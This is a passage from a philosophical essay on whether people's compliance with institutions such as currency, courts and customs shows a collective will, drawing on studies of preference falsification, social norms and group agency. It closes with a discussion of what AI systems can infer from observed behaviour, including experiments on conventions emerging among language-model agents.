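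A false rumour could have had the same effect. If A and B had each heard that somebody was protesting, both would have gone out and found each other there. The chain is also easy to break. If D had needed to see four protesters instead of three, the revolt would have stopped at A, B and C. And ten people who all hated the government as much as A did at first would have stayed at home, each waiting for someone else to start.

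Kuran's own model covers a whole society and gives some people more weight than others, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. He uses it to explain why revolutions surprise even well-informed people. The CIA judged the Shah of Iran very secure 16 months before he fled in January 1979. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution against him, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Shortly before the Tsar fell in 1917, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that people his age would die before the revolution came to Russia.

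Kuran later applied the theory to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never*, arguing that people who hid their dislike of their governments misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. His argument fits the East German who loathed his government in 1980 but saw no way to get rid of it. It also supports Han's objection that a dictatorship can last a long time without most of its subjects accepting it in any strong sense.

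The surprise is weaker evidence for the theory than it may seem. Observers might also fail to foresee a revolution because opinion really changed quickly, or because they misjudged the army. Asking people afterwards doesn't help much, since those who supported the old government now have a reason to say they always hated it. *When do institutions suddenly collapse?* uses computer simulations of Kuran's model to investigate which conditions make such cascades more likely. Simulations can show what follows from a given set of thresholds, but not what thresholds Iranians had in 1978. To find those out, someone would have had to learn people's private opinions while they were still hiding them.

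### What Saudi husbands believed about one another

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tried to discover such opinions in Saudi Arabia, where few wives worked outside the home and husbands commonly had the final say on whether they did. In 2017 they recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. The men came to a hotel in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city, and on average each knew half of the others in his group. They answered anonymously on their phones, and 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. They also guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a prize for the best guess. The average guess was 63 percent, and nearly three quarters of the men guessed too low.

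The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man could choose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. Three to five months later, they phoned the men to ask what their wives had done since.

| | Men not told the true figure | Men told the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up | 23.5% | 32.0% |
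| Wife applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had an interview for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife now worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The first three differences are statistically significant, but the last is not, so the study does not show that more wives ended up in work. The last three also rest on the husbands' own reports, and about a quarter of the men were missing from the follow-up.

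Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately hold an opinion but wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite. The men in the hotel do not quite fit this definition, because on average they still guessed that a majority agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. But when the researchers telephoned, the men who had not seen the true figure guessed that only 44 percent of their neighbours would agree. In either case, an observer who inferred the men's opinions from how few wives worked outside the home would have been badly wrong.

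The men might have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Bursztyn and colleagues checked this with a list experiment in a national survey of about 1,500 married men. One group saw three statements about the labour market and said only how many they agreed with. The other group did the same with those three statements plus the one about women working. Nobody had to reveal which statements he agreed with, but the difference between the two groups' average numbers gives the share who agreed with the extra one. That share was 80 percent, compared with 82 percent when the researchers asked directly.

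In a later survey, 59 percent of men said they rarely or very rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives. Those who discussed it very rarely were wrong by 40 percentage points on average, and those who discussed it very often by 4. Silence may have caused these errors, but men who wrongly expected disapproval may also have avoided the subject.

Even so, the false belief may not have been the only obstacle, since some of the Saudi men may not have wanted their own wives to work. They agreed that women should be *allowed* to work, but a man can believe that and still hope his own wife will stay at home. About two thirds of those who saw the true figure still preferred the gift card. The men in Riyadh all had some college education, and nobody asked their wives what they wanted. A separate experiment involved about 300 women who had applied to do telephone surveys from home.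 When the survey company told some of them how many men approved, the share who chose a better-paid version of the job outside the home rose from 18 to 33 percent.

A study of 477 students in Riyadh makes the men's wishes look more mixed. Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang (2023), in *A Family of Norms*, confirmed that students underestimated support for women working. But only 14 percent of the male students and 23 percent of the female students disagreed that family life suffers if a mother has a full-time job, and the students guessed this lack of support correctly. Learning how many people supported women's work did not make them more accepting of working mothers, and it made one of their related opinions more negative. So the same population can be mistaken about one of its norms and right about a closely related one. Someone who asked only about women working would conclude that the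 custom had little real support, though the answers about family life alone might lead to the opposite conclusion.

Researchers have found similar mistakes about other people's views in many places. The working paper *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023, revised January 2026) reports that misperceptions of gender norms are pervasive across 60 countries. The survey covered roughly 66,000 people in late 2020 and early 2021, according to the Stanford King Center's *Surprising insights from a global study on perceptions of gender norms*. *Norms Behind Closed Doors* (Boltz, Bustelo and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,732 couples with young children in Bogotá. Almost all of them supported working mothers, but both men and women underestimated how many others did, especially how many men. Telling some of the couples the true figures did not change their own attitudes,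 but it made the men 7 to 8 percentage points more likely to nominate their wives for a career course instead of taking it themselves. The researchers measured these effects within weeks, so the study does not show whether the effects lasted.

Evidence from Tunisia points the other way. Goedhuys, Mahé and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring social norms towards women and work in Tunisia*, surveyed young people in poor neighbourhoods. Between 68 and 87 percent thought it appropriate for women to work outside the home, depending on the measure, and support was much lower in a list experiment than in answers to direct questions. The researchers concluded that young Tunisians judged their peers' views fairly accurately. Had the researchers relied on the direct answers, they might have mistaken polite exaggeration for hidden support. Lawson (2024), in *Misperception of peer beliefs reinforces inequitable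 gender norms among Tanzanian men*, raises the same worry about much of this research, because it relies on what people say about themselves, which can be for show, like the sign in the greengrocer's window. The list experiment in Saudi Arabia is a good answer to that worry for that country, but it does not settle the matter for the others.

### How many dissenters it takes

What people do can change when a false belief is corrected, but also when some people stop conforming and refuse to start again. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how many people this takes. They put volunteers into online groups where any two players could be paired. Each pair saw a photograph of a face, and both players earned money if they gave it the same name. Each group soon settled on one name. Then confederates of the researchers, posing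 as ordinary players, began to use a different name and kept using it whatever their partners did.

The researchers' model predicted that a group would switch to the new name once confederates made up about 25 percent of it. Five groups with a smaller share of confederates kept the old name, and five with at least that share switched. The Atlantic's *The Tipping Point When Minority Views Take Over* (2018) also gives 25 percent as the critical share.

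A quarter of the group is enough, if it never gives way, because players knew only what their own recent partners had done. Some players will by chance meet several dissenters in a row and switch. The rest then meet the new name more often, and some of them switch too. A player who knew what everyone was doing should have switched only when more than half of the group used the new name, since the two names were equally good.

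The players presumably did not care what they called the face, as long as they matched. Their shared use of the old name did not show that they preferred it, nor had they come to prefer the new one when they all switched. So a committed quarter can change what everyone does without changing what anyone else wants. The experiment suggests that a stubborn minority can make a custom collapse, so we cannot assume, as Kuran's theory might encourage us to hope, that a collapse means the majority has finally got its way.

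The 25 percent figure should not be applied to politics. The Atlantic mentions gay marriage, smoking bans and legal marijuana as cases where American opinion reversed within about twenty years. People have views on these subjects for their own sake, whereas the players in the experiment earned small sums for agreeing with strangers. Nobody in the experiment punished dissenters, as a government or a family might. Under other conditions, the critical share could be much higher or lower.

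### Sweden moves to the right

Until 1967 Swedes drove on the left, although people in Norway and Finland drove on the right and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left. In an advisory referendum in October 1955, about 83 percent of those who voted wanted to stay on the left. Parliament decided in 1963 to change anyway. Just before 5 a.m. on Sunday 3 September 1967, the drivers on the roads stopped, moved to the other side and drove on.

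Compliance with a rule does not show support for it. Nearly all Swedish drivers kept left on Saturday and right on Sunday. If their compliance had shown which rule they supported, they would have had to change their minds overnight.

A Swede who drove on the right that Sunday might have had any of these attitudes:

- She thought it better for the country to drive on the right.
- She preferred the left but thought parliament was entitled to decide.
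- She thought parliament had no business overruling the voters, but she did not want to hit an oncoming car.

Only the first driver supported the new rule. The second accepted the authority that made it, and the third accepted neither. All three drove the same way because everyone has an overwhelming reason to drive on the same side of the road as everyone else.

Drivers' compliance is therefore weak evidence even that Swedes accepted parliament's authority. The success of the change is slightly better evidence, because it depended on drivers expecting one another to move over at the same moment. They would hardly have expected this if people had usually ignored parliament's decisions. But a driver can expect others to follow parliament without thinking that she ought to follow it herself. Swedish voters could also have removed the government in secret ballots in 1964 and 1968, but they kept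 it both times. That suggests most of them did not regard the change as an outrage, although they had many other things to vote about.

People show more clearly that they accept an authority when they follow a decision that they dislike and that harms their interests, even though nobody can force them to. If a president loses an election and leaves office while the army is still loyal to him, that is strong evidence that he accepts the authority of elections, but no evidence that he wanted his opponent to win.

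Only about 53 percent of the electorate took part in the 1955 referendum, so the 83 percent who voted to keep driving on the left were about 44 percent of those entitled to vote. The result also cannot show what Swedes wanted twelve years later, after many more of them had bought cars and the government had campaigned for the change. It does show that a clear majority of voters in 1955 opposed the rule that almost everyone would follow in 1967.

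### When going along is better evidence

Compliance is sometimes good evidence of support. Suppose a block of 200 flats has a rota for its shared laundry. The residents vote on the rota by secret ballot every spring, anyone can complain about it at the monthly meeting, and the block next door has similar flats at the same rent and no rota. If the rota has lasted twenty years with only a handful of votes against it and few complaints, it is unreasonable to think the residents secretly hate it, because people who did would have voted against it, complained or moved next door.

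Secret votes, open criticism and the chance to leave all make opponents behave differently from supporters, whereas both might display the greengrocer's sign. Rousseau relied on something similar when he counted a people's silence as consent only if they were free to object. Kuran should agree about secret votes, since he defines a private preference by what a person would do in one. A vote can also get people out of an equilibrium none of them wants. For example, the merchants stuck with the old unit could all vote for the new one and switch on the same day. Havel, too, thought public competition for power prevents official ideology from losing touch with reality altogether.

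These opportunities have to be real as well as legal. Hume's passenger is free to leave the ship, but he would drown. A person can lose friends over lawful criticism. Sunstein (2025), in *Preference Falsification*, applies Kuran's idea to the United States to help explain why events such as the elections of Barack Obama and Donald Trump were hard to anticipate. No law stopped the couples in Bogotá from saying that they supported working mothers, but they still underestimated how many others agreed with them.

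People may also pass up a real chance to object because they do not care. A resident of the flats who does her washing at her mother's house has no reason to vote against the rota, and no particular wish to keep it. A low number of objections is good evidence that few people mind an institution very much. It is weaker evidence that people want it, and it does not show that they would choose it over an alternative nobody has offered them.

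People get no vote on whether to have money and private property, and they cannot easily opt out of either. Some people criticise both. The rest may be content, resigned or not thinking about the question, and even a century of people buying and selling does not show how many are in each group.

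## Whether mass acceptance meets the conditions for a collective will

Even if every user of a currency were privately glad to have it, that would not show that the population wanted it as a body. For that, the population would need an attitude of its own, one that set its aims and could guide somebody acting on its behalf. Not everything can have such an attitude. A rush-hour crowd, for instance, does not seem to want anything, although everyone in it wants to get home. Philosophers call a thing that can have aims and act on them an agent.

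### What it takes for a group to be an agent

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit developed an influential account of group agents together. They began with what any agent needs, including an animal or a robot, and then asked which groups meet those conditions. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three:

- An agent has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
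- It has states that motivate it, which serve as its goals.
- It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of its goals and in line with its beliefs.

In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) illustrates these conditions with a robot that sets fallen bottles and glasses upright on a table. Its sensors detect a fallen bottle, and it adjusts its wheels and levers to the bottle's size and distance. A sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, but Pettit does not count it as an agent, because an agent has to keep pursuing its goal through more significant changes than a shift in the sun's angle.

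An agent's states must also be reasonably consistent, since a robot that registered the same bottle as both standing and fallen could not act sensibly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit's earlier work set three requirements for a group to have intentions: its attitudes must be compatible with one another, it must draw the conclusions and do the things they commit it to, and it must form a view on everything relevant to what it intends. The encyclopedia questions whether these requirements are minimal. People fall short of them all the time and still have intentions. But a person who notices that two of her beliefs conflict can usually give one up, so it seems fair to ask that a group at least have some way to find and repair the conflicts that would stop it from acting.

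### The users of a currency and the state that issues it

A population that uses money and obeys courts comes closest to meeting the first condition. Almost everyone believes that certain notes are money and that judges can impose fines, and they know that almost everyone else believes it too. But these common beliefs cover very little. An agent that wanted to keep its currency sound would have to track how many notes there were and how fast prices were rising, and most people have only vague and differing impressions of either.

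A goal is harder to find. Suppose a rumour spreads that the banks are about to fail. Every depositor wants them to survive and knows that the others do too. But each does best to take out her savings before the rest do, and so the banks fail. The depositors' shared wish did not direct what they did as a group. The same can happen in courts. If judges start taking bribes, every litigant may hate the practice and still do best by paying.

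One could object that an agent does not need anyone to direct it. Pettit accepts that a hive of bees is a group agent, although no bee is in charge. Markets can look similar. When a bad harvest raises the price of grain, merchants import more, and people in the city still have food. Pettit thinks that human beings cannot form an agent as bees do, because whatever a person contributes to a group is her own action, which she can in principle answer for, whereas a bee's contribution is more or less mechanical. This distinguishes merchants from bees, but it does not clearly rule out that the merchants' actions could form the same kind of pattern.

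List's argument for believing in group agents gives a better reply. He thinks we should believe that a group is an agent if we cannot explain its behaviour without treating it as one. We do not need to do this for the pedestrians in a street, or even for workers on strike, who do act together. The merchants buy grain where it is cheap and sell it where it is dear, which is enough to explain the shipments. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), List allows that the industrial working class may also be too amorphous to be an agent. A whole population of currency users is even more amorphous.

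The state that acts in the population's name meets the conditions much better than the population does. Its statisticians measure prices, it sets objectives through laws and budgets, and its central bank can raise interest rates when inflation gets too high. List counts states as group agents and points out that scholars often model the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War as two players in a game. Members of such an agent may disagree deeply about what it should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls governments "meta-institutions" because they organise other institutions, so a state can have aims for institutions such as money and the courts.

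Even if citizens are members of the state, they need not share its aims. Pettit holds that the members of a group agent must go along with it intentionally, but not necessarily voluntarily. A man who takes a job he hates because he would otherwise starve still helps to make up the company he works for. A citizen who pays her taxes only to stay out of prison may likewise help to make up the state, as long as she foresees that her money will keep it going. A state can therefore have a will that many of its members oppose.

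### A decree and three blocs

Suppose a provincial governor decrees that every household must hand over a tenth of its grain. The province has three blocs of equal size. They all agree that the decree binds them if and only if the governor's office has authority and that authority covers the decree.

The loyalists think both conditions hold. The constitutionalists accept the office but think its charter gives it no power over grain. The rebels read the charter as the loyalists do but think the charter is void and the office has no authority.

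| Bloc | Does this office have authority? | Does its authority cover this decree? | Does the decree bind us? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Constitutionalists | Yes | No | No |
| Rebels | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every bloc is consistent, but the majority views are not. The poll about the Saturday market had the same pattern, and there it hardly mattered, because a poll is only a summary. It matters more to a household with a grain collector at the door. In Searle's notation, the collector needs this to be true:

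*We accept (the governor has power (the governor takes a tenth of the grain))*

The household has to pay if "we accept" means that majorities accept the office and its power over grain, but not if it means that a majority accepts the decree. The opinions of the three blocs do not determine which of these is the province's view.

Pettit describes how an organised group can deal with this. Its members vote on each question in turn and check the result against their earlier votes. If the votes conflict, they discuss which one to give up. The blocs could end up with any of four consistent positions. They could decide that the decree binds them, that the governor's authority does not cover it, or that the office has no authority, and each of these would overrule one majority. They could also deny both the authority and its reach, which would overrule two majorities and match no bloc's opinion.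 Pettit adds that similar conflicts can arise under roughly any rule that derives a group's views from its members' views one question at a time. The group therefore has to decide which position to take, because counting its members' opinions cannot settle the matter.

A population that merely lives under the governor never meets to settle its views, though those views need not conflict. If nearly everyone were a loyalist, the majorities would be consistent, and the collector could reasonably say that the province accepted the decree. The example shows only that acceptance does not guarantee consistency or provide a way to restore it.

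### Who owns the water in a cloud

Pettit gives an example of people who act together without forming an agent. Strangers on a beach see a child drowning and make a human chain into the water to save it. Nothing about the group determines what it would have done if they had found a life raft nearby, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff instead. We could only guess what plan such helpful people would have thought of. A company or a club, by contrast, has procedures for making new plans, so there is often a fact about how it would respond to a new situation.

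The same test applies to the acceptance of property. Suppose a farmer sets up a newly invented machine that draws water out of passing clouds, and his neighbour downwind gets less rain. Everyone in the country has always accepted that farmers own their land, that hunters own the game they catch and that nobody owns the river. If clouds are like the space just above a field, the water belongs to the farmer while it is over his land. If they are like game, it belongs to whoever captures it first. If they are like the river, nobody owns it, and the neighbour may have a good complaint. All three answers fit everything people have accepted so far, so in accepting property they have not taken a view on who owns the water in clouds.

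People's existing views settle some new questions. A banknote printed tomorrow will be money, because people already accept notes of that type. Pettit also thinks we can expect a group to draw the obvious conclusions from its views, even if nobody has stated them. But existing views do not settle the farmer's case. A pollster might find a clear majority for the farmer, but most people would have formed their opinions only when she asked.

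People may have accepted that courts settle such disputes. If so, the country will have an answer once a judge gives one, and people will in a sense have accepted it in advance, much as they accept coins the mint has not yet made. But the judge could have given any of the three answers without contradicting anything people had accepted.

### The case for a will

A defender of the popular will might reply that List and Pettit's conditions suit companies and committees, and that a people can want something without being organised like a company. Acceptance does have several features one would expect of a will. People share it, know they share it, and can withdraw it. It also gives presidents and judges powers that bind even those who dislike them. Searle argues that all political power comes from below, in dictatorships and democracies alike, although leaders exercise it from above. He cites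 the end of apartheid in South Africa and the collapse of communism as cases where many people withdrew their acceptance and a system of statuses fell. If a people can bring down its institutions this way, it seems to keep them by choice for as long as it accepts them.

This is a serious argument, but it confuses what people could do together with what they have chosen. A hundred people walking past a fallen tree could lift it off the road together, but they have not decided to leave it there. Searle says that individuals typically feel powerless, as if the authorities did not depend on them in any way. This is why he thinks revolutionaries need to create a new collective attitude, such as class consciousness or student solidarity. They would have less need to do so if the population already had a will and only had to change it. The opponents of apartheid included organised bodies such as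 the African National Congress, which had leaders and a programme and could decide what to demand. Its campaigns are good evidence of what it wanted, but they do not show that South Africans as a whole once had a will to keep apartheid, least of all the black majority, who could not vote on it.

Withdrawing acceptance also ends an institution without settling what replaces it. Czechs and Slovaks rejected the same government in 1989, and by 1993 they were living in two states.

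### The case against a will

Pettit takes from Thomas Hobbes the idea that a group's authorised spokesperson settles what the group thinks rather than reporting it. When a company's board announces that the company will close a factory, the announcement makes this the company's intention. A pollster who announces that the public supports the pound is only reporting what the public thinks, and she may be wrong.

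For the same reason, an organised group can make promises. A government can promise its lenders that it will repay them in ten years, when other ministers will be in office, but nobody can promise on behalf of the people who use its banknotes that they will still accept the notes next year. These people also have no procedure for changing their minds together. The merchants had none either, and they went on using the old unit although they all preferred the newer one.

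Searle gives little support to the idea that a society as a whole has a will. On his account, a society can exist even if its members share no collective attitude. Mostly the same Americans accept the dollar, marriage and the Supreme Court, but they accept each separately, and these acceptances do not add up to an attitude of American society. Searle even explains society's power over its members in terms of individuals, each of whom can punish others for breaking the community's norms. If a woman's neighbours stop greeting her because she has married outside her religion, each may feel entitled to shun her, but society as a whole need not have decided anything.

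A society could still have a shared attitude. In a small, close community, everyone might want the same thing and know it. But anyone who claims that a society has such an attitude has to show it, and cannot infer it from the existence of the society and its institutions.

### What dissenters reject

A collective will also needs definite content, and dissent makes it hard to say what a population's acceptance contains. Searle replied to critics who raised this problem that people can collectively accept a status even if every one of them thinks it is a bad thing. This reply defends his theory of institutions but undermines the case for a collective will, because an attitude that people can hold toward something they all disapprove of can hardly determine what the group aims at.

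Flynn (2012), in *A Realer Institutional Reality*, tries to give acceptance more content by arguing that people accept many institutions because of beliefs about the world apart from those institutions. The ancient Egyptians believed that the Pharaoh was descended from the sun god, and the American revolutionaries believed that human beings had rights that no government had given them. Flynn compares such beliefs to an umpire's call, which makes a pitch count as a strike but is also supposed to be right about where the ball went. The Pharaoh had his powers only because people believed in his descent, but they took his descent to be a fact and so did not think they were giving him those powers.

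On this view, people can dissent by denying a belief on which an institution rests, which goes deeper than disliking a rule. A boy may hate playing tee-ball, and a voter may think the bankruptcy laws are too lenient, without denying any such belief. The early Christians in Rome did deny one when they rejected the Roman gods. They refused to take part in activities that implied belief in those gods, but their other beliefs led them to accept much of the government's power.

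Flynn explains better than Searle what such people were objecting to. Even if nearly all Romans had shared one belief about their gods and their government, that belief would not by itself have set a goal, so it would not have supplied the single content that a collective will requires. The Christians also show that people can accept the same thing for different reasons. A Christian might have paid a tax because he thought that God had put rulers in their place, while a priest of Jupiter paid it because he thought that the gods favoured Rome. They agreed about the tax but would have disagreed about almost any question that depended on the reason for paying it.

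Flynn expects an institution to become precarious when too few people believe the claims behind it, though it may still last a long time. On Flynn's reading of Havel, people in communist Czechoslovakia generally knew that the official ideology was false, yet the regime survived for eleven years after Havel's essay appeared.

### Accepting a way of deciding

Perhaps people accept a way of making decisions, such as an election, and the decisions express the collective will that acceptance alone does not. This answer avoids several of the difficulties. An election produces a result even when voters disagree. A legislature can pass a law about clouds and later repeal it, and a government can speak and make promises. The answer also allows for dissent. Searle remarked in 2002 that many Americans did not want George W. Bush as president, and that some thought he had gained the office illegitimately,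 but that with very few exceptions they went on recognising his powers.

It is hard to explain how a population could authorise a procedure before it had one. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a similar puzzle for Pettit's theory. On that theory, people become a group agent by undertaking to reason together, but it seems only an existing group agent could undertake this.

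The United States Constitution contains a similar circle, as Flynn points out. It is valid because state conventions ratified it, and their votes counted as ratification because Article VII of the Constitution itself says that the approval of nine conventions is enough. The founders' belief that power comes from the people did not settle which procedure should count as ratification. They could have used the existing state legislatures or a direct popular vote instead, and many people could not vote for the convention delegates.

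Pettit's notion of acquiescence can explain how a population without a will comes to have a state with one. Each person only has to go along with a procedure and accept that others will too, so no joint act of authorisation is needed. A joint commitment in Gilbert's sense would be a firmer basis, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the awkward result that one citizen might then be able to hold all the others to it. Still, "authorise" is a rather strong word for going along with a procedure. People who go along with elections because they think elections are a fair way to decide have good reason to regard the result as their own decision even when they lose, but those who do so only because they see no way to avoid it lack that reason.

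With that qualification, the answer seems right, as long as we distinguish the decision from what people had already accepted. Swedes had used the krona since the 1870s, but using it was not a decision to keep it. In September 2003 the government asked them whether to adopt the euro, about 56 percent of those who voted said no, and Sweden kept the krona. Sweden made this decision by holding a referendum and respecting the result. In 1955 an even larger majority had voted to keep driving on the left, but eight years later parliament decided to switch to the right. That was also a decision by the Swedish state, although it went against what most of the voters had asked for.

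## What an AI could learn from acceptance, and whether it should be guided by it

Sweden's government found out what voters thought of the krona by asking them in a referendum. An AI system that learns about people by observing them mostly sees them going along with existing institutions. It might process millions of payments in kronor without learning what any payer thinks of the currency.

Suppose such a system considers three explanations of why a woman uses her country's currency. She may endorse it, she may be resigned to it, or she may fear the penalty for using foreign money. The system starts by giving these explanations probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. Then it sees her buy bread with the national currency. If each explanation predicts this purchase with probability 0.99, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, gives:

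*P(she endorses it, given that she uses it) = 0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.99) = 0.5*

The 0.99 cancels out, and the odds stay at 5 to 3 to 2. A million more purchases would not change them, because each would multiply all three probabilities by the same number. The system's conclusion therefore depends only on its starting assumptions. If its designers built it to assume that people mostly do what they want, it will report that the public supports the currency, even though the purchases are no evidence of that support.

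To learn more, the system needs evidence that the three explanations predict differently. Here are some invented probabilities:

| What she does | If she endorses the currency | If she is resigned to it | If she is afraid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses it today | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Still uses it after the penalty ends | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Says in an anonymous survey that she wants to keep it | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

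If the government repeals the penalty and she goes on using the currency, the probability that she was afraid falls from 20 percent to about 8. But the odds of endorsement over resignation stay at 5 to 3, because a resigned person also has no reason to stop. If she then says in the survey that she wants to keep the currency, the probability of endorsement rises to about 80 percent. This assumes that her answer depends only on her attitude, and the survey helps only if she trusts that it is anonymous.

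### Learning a rule from what people leave undone

An observer can learn more when people pass up something they would otherwise want. Buying bread with the local currency is in the buyer's interest whatever she thinks of the currency. But if hungry people keep walking past a neighbour's apple tree, there is probably a rule against picking the apples.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, turned this idea into a method. Their simulated agents eat apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Agents have their own territories, and some have the role of farmer or cleaner. One rule forbids an agent to enter a spot with apples on someone else's territory. Another obliges cleaners to clean the river within 20 time steps once it is more than 30 percent dirty. A newcomer does not know the rules, but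 it assumes that everyone else follows the same ones while otherwise pursuing their own interests. It then learns as follows:

1. It starts with a list of 68 possible rules and considers each of them unlikely.
2. For each rule, it works out how the others would probably act if that rule were in force.
3. It watches what they actually do and applies Bayes' rule, so rules that made those actions likely become more probable.
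4. It obeys any rule whose probability has passed a threshold.

For example, suppose a hungry agent would walk past an apple with probability 0.2 if there were no rule and 0.95 if there were one. A newcomer that initially gives the rule a 5 percent chance would raise that estimate to 20 percent after seeing one agent walk past, 54 percent after two, 85 percent after three and 96 percent after four.

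With three experienced agents to watch, the newcomer learned most of five rules within 300 steps. Earlier methods, which learned habits by trial and error, had needed millions of steps. On average the newcomer found 83 percent of the real rules, but only 32 percent of the rules it inferred were real. For instance, it concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 percent dirty, because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty. It also often missed the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples, because the farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay him and often failed.

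Better methods could reduce these errors, but they would not show why the agents obey. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave their agents an internal penalty for breaking rules. If the agents had instead obeyed out of fear of a guard, they could have made the same movements, and the newcomer would have learned the same rules. The method is designed to identify which rules are in force, without determining why people follow them.

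In another experiment, the researchers put three learners together with no established rules. Each tried out rules it thought might exist, and the others took this as evidence that they did. The group converged on a shared set of rules, many of which served no purpose. An observer would have been wrong to assume that rules this widely followed must express some aim of the group.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that punishment could be evidence of a rule as well as a reason to obey it, but they did not test this. Punishment is central to the research of the economist Gillian Hadfield. Her *Alignment is social* (2025) describes projects in which an AI agent joins an established group of agents. Some newcomers are told to pay special attention to what the others punish, and her laboratory is investigating whether this helps them find out which authority the group follows and detect "silly rules",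 which have arbitrary content. Silly rules are a good test because a newcomer cannot guess them by asking what would be useful.

Punishment is better evidence than compliance that people treat something as wrong. But Hadfield points out that people also punish because others may punish them if they don't. A shopkeeper who reports Havel's greengrocer for not displaying the sign in his window may be just as frightened as the greengrocer. The AI still has to determine whether the shopkeeper endorses the rule, is resigned to it or is afraid, as it would if he had merely complied.

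### Language models that agree on a letter

AI systems can also form conventions. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested this with groups of 24 agents, all running on the same language model. In each interaction, two agents picked at random each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 otherwise. Each agent could see only its own last five interactions. The researchers told the agents to maximise their own points and did not mention the group.

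All four models the researchers tested nevertheless settled on a single letter for the whole group. Three of them did so within 15 rounds, while the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups with 26 letters to choose from.

The agents later used the same letter for the reason Lewis gives, which is that it had worked with others. But his definition also requires common knowledge of the pattern, and these agents had no information that a population existed. When the researchers described the game to several models and asked who they were playing against, they always answered that they had a single opponent. So a practice can spread through a whole population without its members planning it or knowing that it exists.

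The agents' individual preferences do not fully explain the group's choice of letter either. In one test with only the letters Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 percent of the time in their first interaction, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. A bias appeared once they had memories. After an agent had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, it chose M next in 85 percent of cases. When the letters in that history were swapped, unbiased agents would have chosen Q just as often, but these agents did so in only 45 percent of cases. Differences like this tipped whole groups towards M.

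Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that a group can settle on the word its members initially choose less often. Given the words "straight" and "gay", single Llama agents chose "straight" more often, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". In large enough groups, every run that reached agreement ended with the same word. Inferring the agents' initial preferences from the group's choice would therefore have given the wrong answer.

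Flint Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the rival letter. These agents had to make up between 2 and 67 percent of the group to overturn the convention, depending on the model and on which letter was established. We therefore can't use the 25 percent threshold that Centola and colleagues found among human players to predict how easily a group of AI agents will change its practice.

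Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might only be repeating accounts of such experiments from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) argued that a model which recognised the game would identify repeating whatever had just worked as the best move. If every agent did this rigidly, different pairs would get stuck on different letters and the group would never agree. The reply added that a memorised script would not explain why a committed minority can overturn a convention.

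A later test partly supports each side. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a similar game with newer models. At first, with the names shown to every agent in the same order, the agents agreed largely because they already leaned towards the same names. When each agent saw the names in its own order, groups running on seven of eight models still reached agreement, but they took one and a half to two and a half times as long. Interaction therefore explains some of the agreement. Bin Tareaf also found that models often resembled people at the start of other economic games but not at the end, so it would be rash to use such groups to predict how human conventions will develop.

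### A custom in a restaurant

An AI system can learn that a rule is in force and still have to decide whether to follow it. In an imaginary town, restaurants have seated members of a minority in a back room for a hundred years. An owner who seats them at the front loses customers, and hardly anyone complains about this in public. The restaurants now all use the same AI assistant to take bookings, and one owner asks it where to seat a family from the minority.

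Developers commonly ask people which of two answers is better, then train a language model to give answers that score well by these judgments. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that this amounts to a vote whose rule nobody has openly chosen. Under ideal conditions, this training ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the probability that a random person prefers an answer to a randomly drawn alternative.

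Suppose 100 people rank three possible answers to the owner. Fifty-one of them put "at the front" first, "that's up to you" second, and "in the back room" third. The other 49 put "that's up to you" first, "in the back room" second, and "at the front" third.

| Answer | Share preferring it to each of the others | Average |
|---|---|---|
| At the front | 51% and 51% | 51% |
| That's up to you | 49% and 100% | 74.5% |
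| In the back room | 49% and 0% | 24.5% |

The evasive answer wins, although a majority prefers "at the front" to either alternative. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers first reduce each comparison to a majority verdict, in which case "at the front" would win. The same 100 people would give the assistant different instructions depending on a training step that most of them have never heard of. As with the poll about the Saturday market, the result is a summary made by a certain rule, and it would be a mistake to call it what the town wants.

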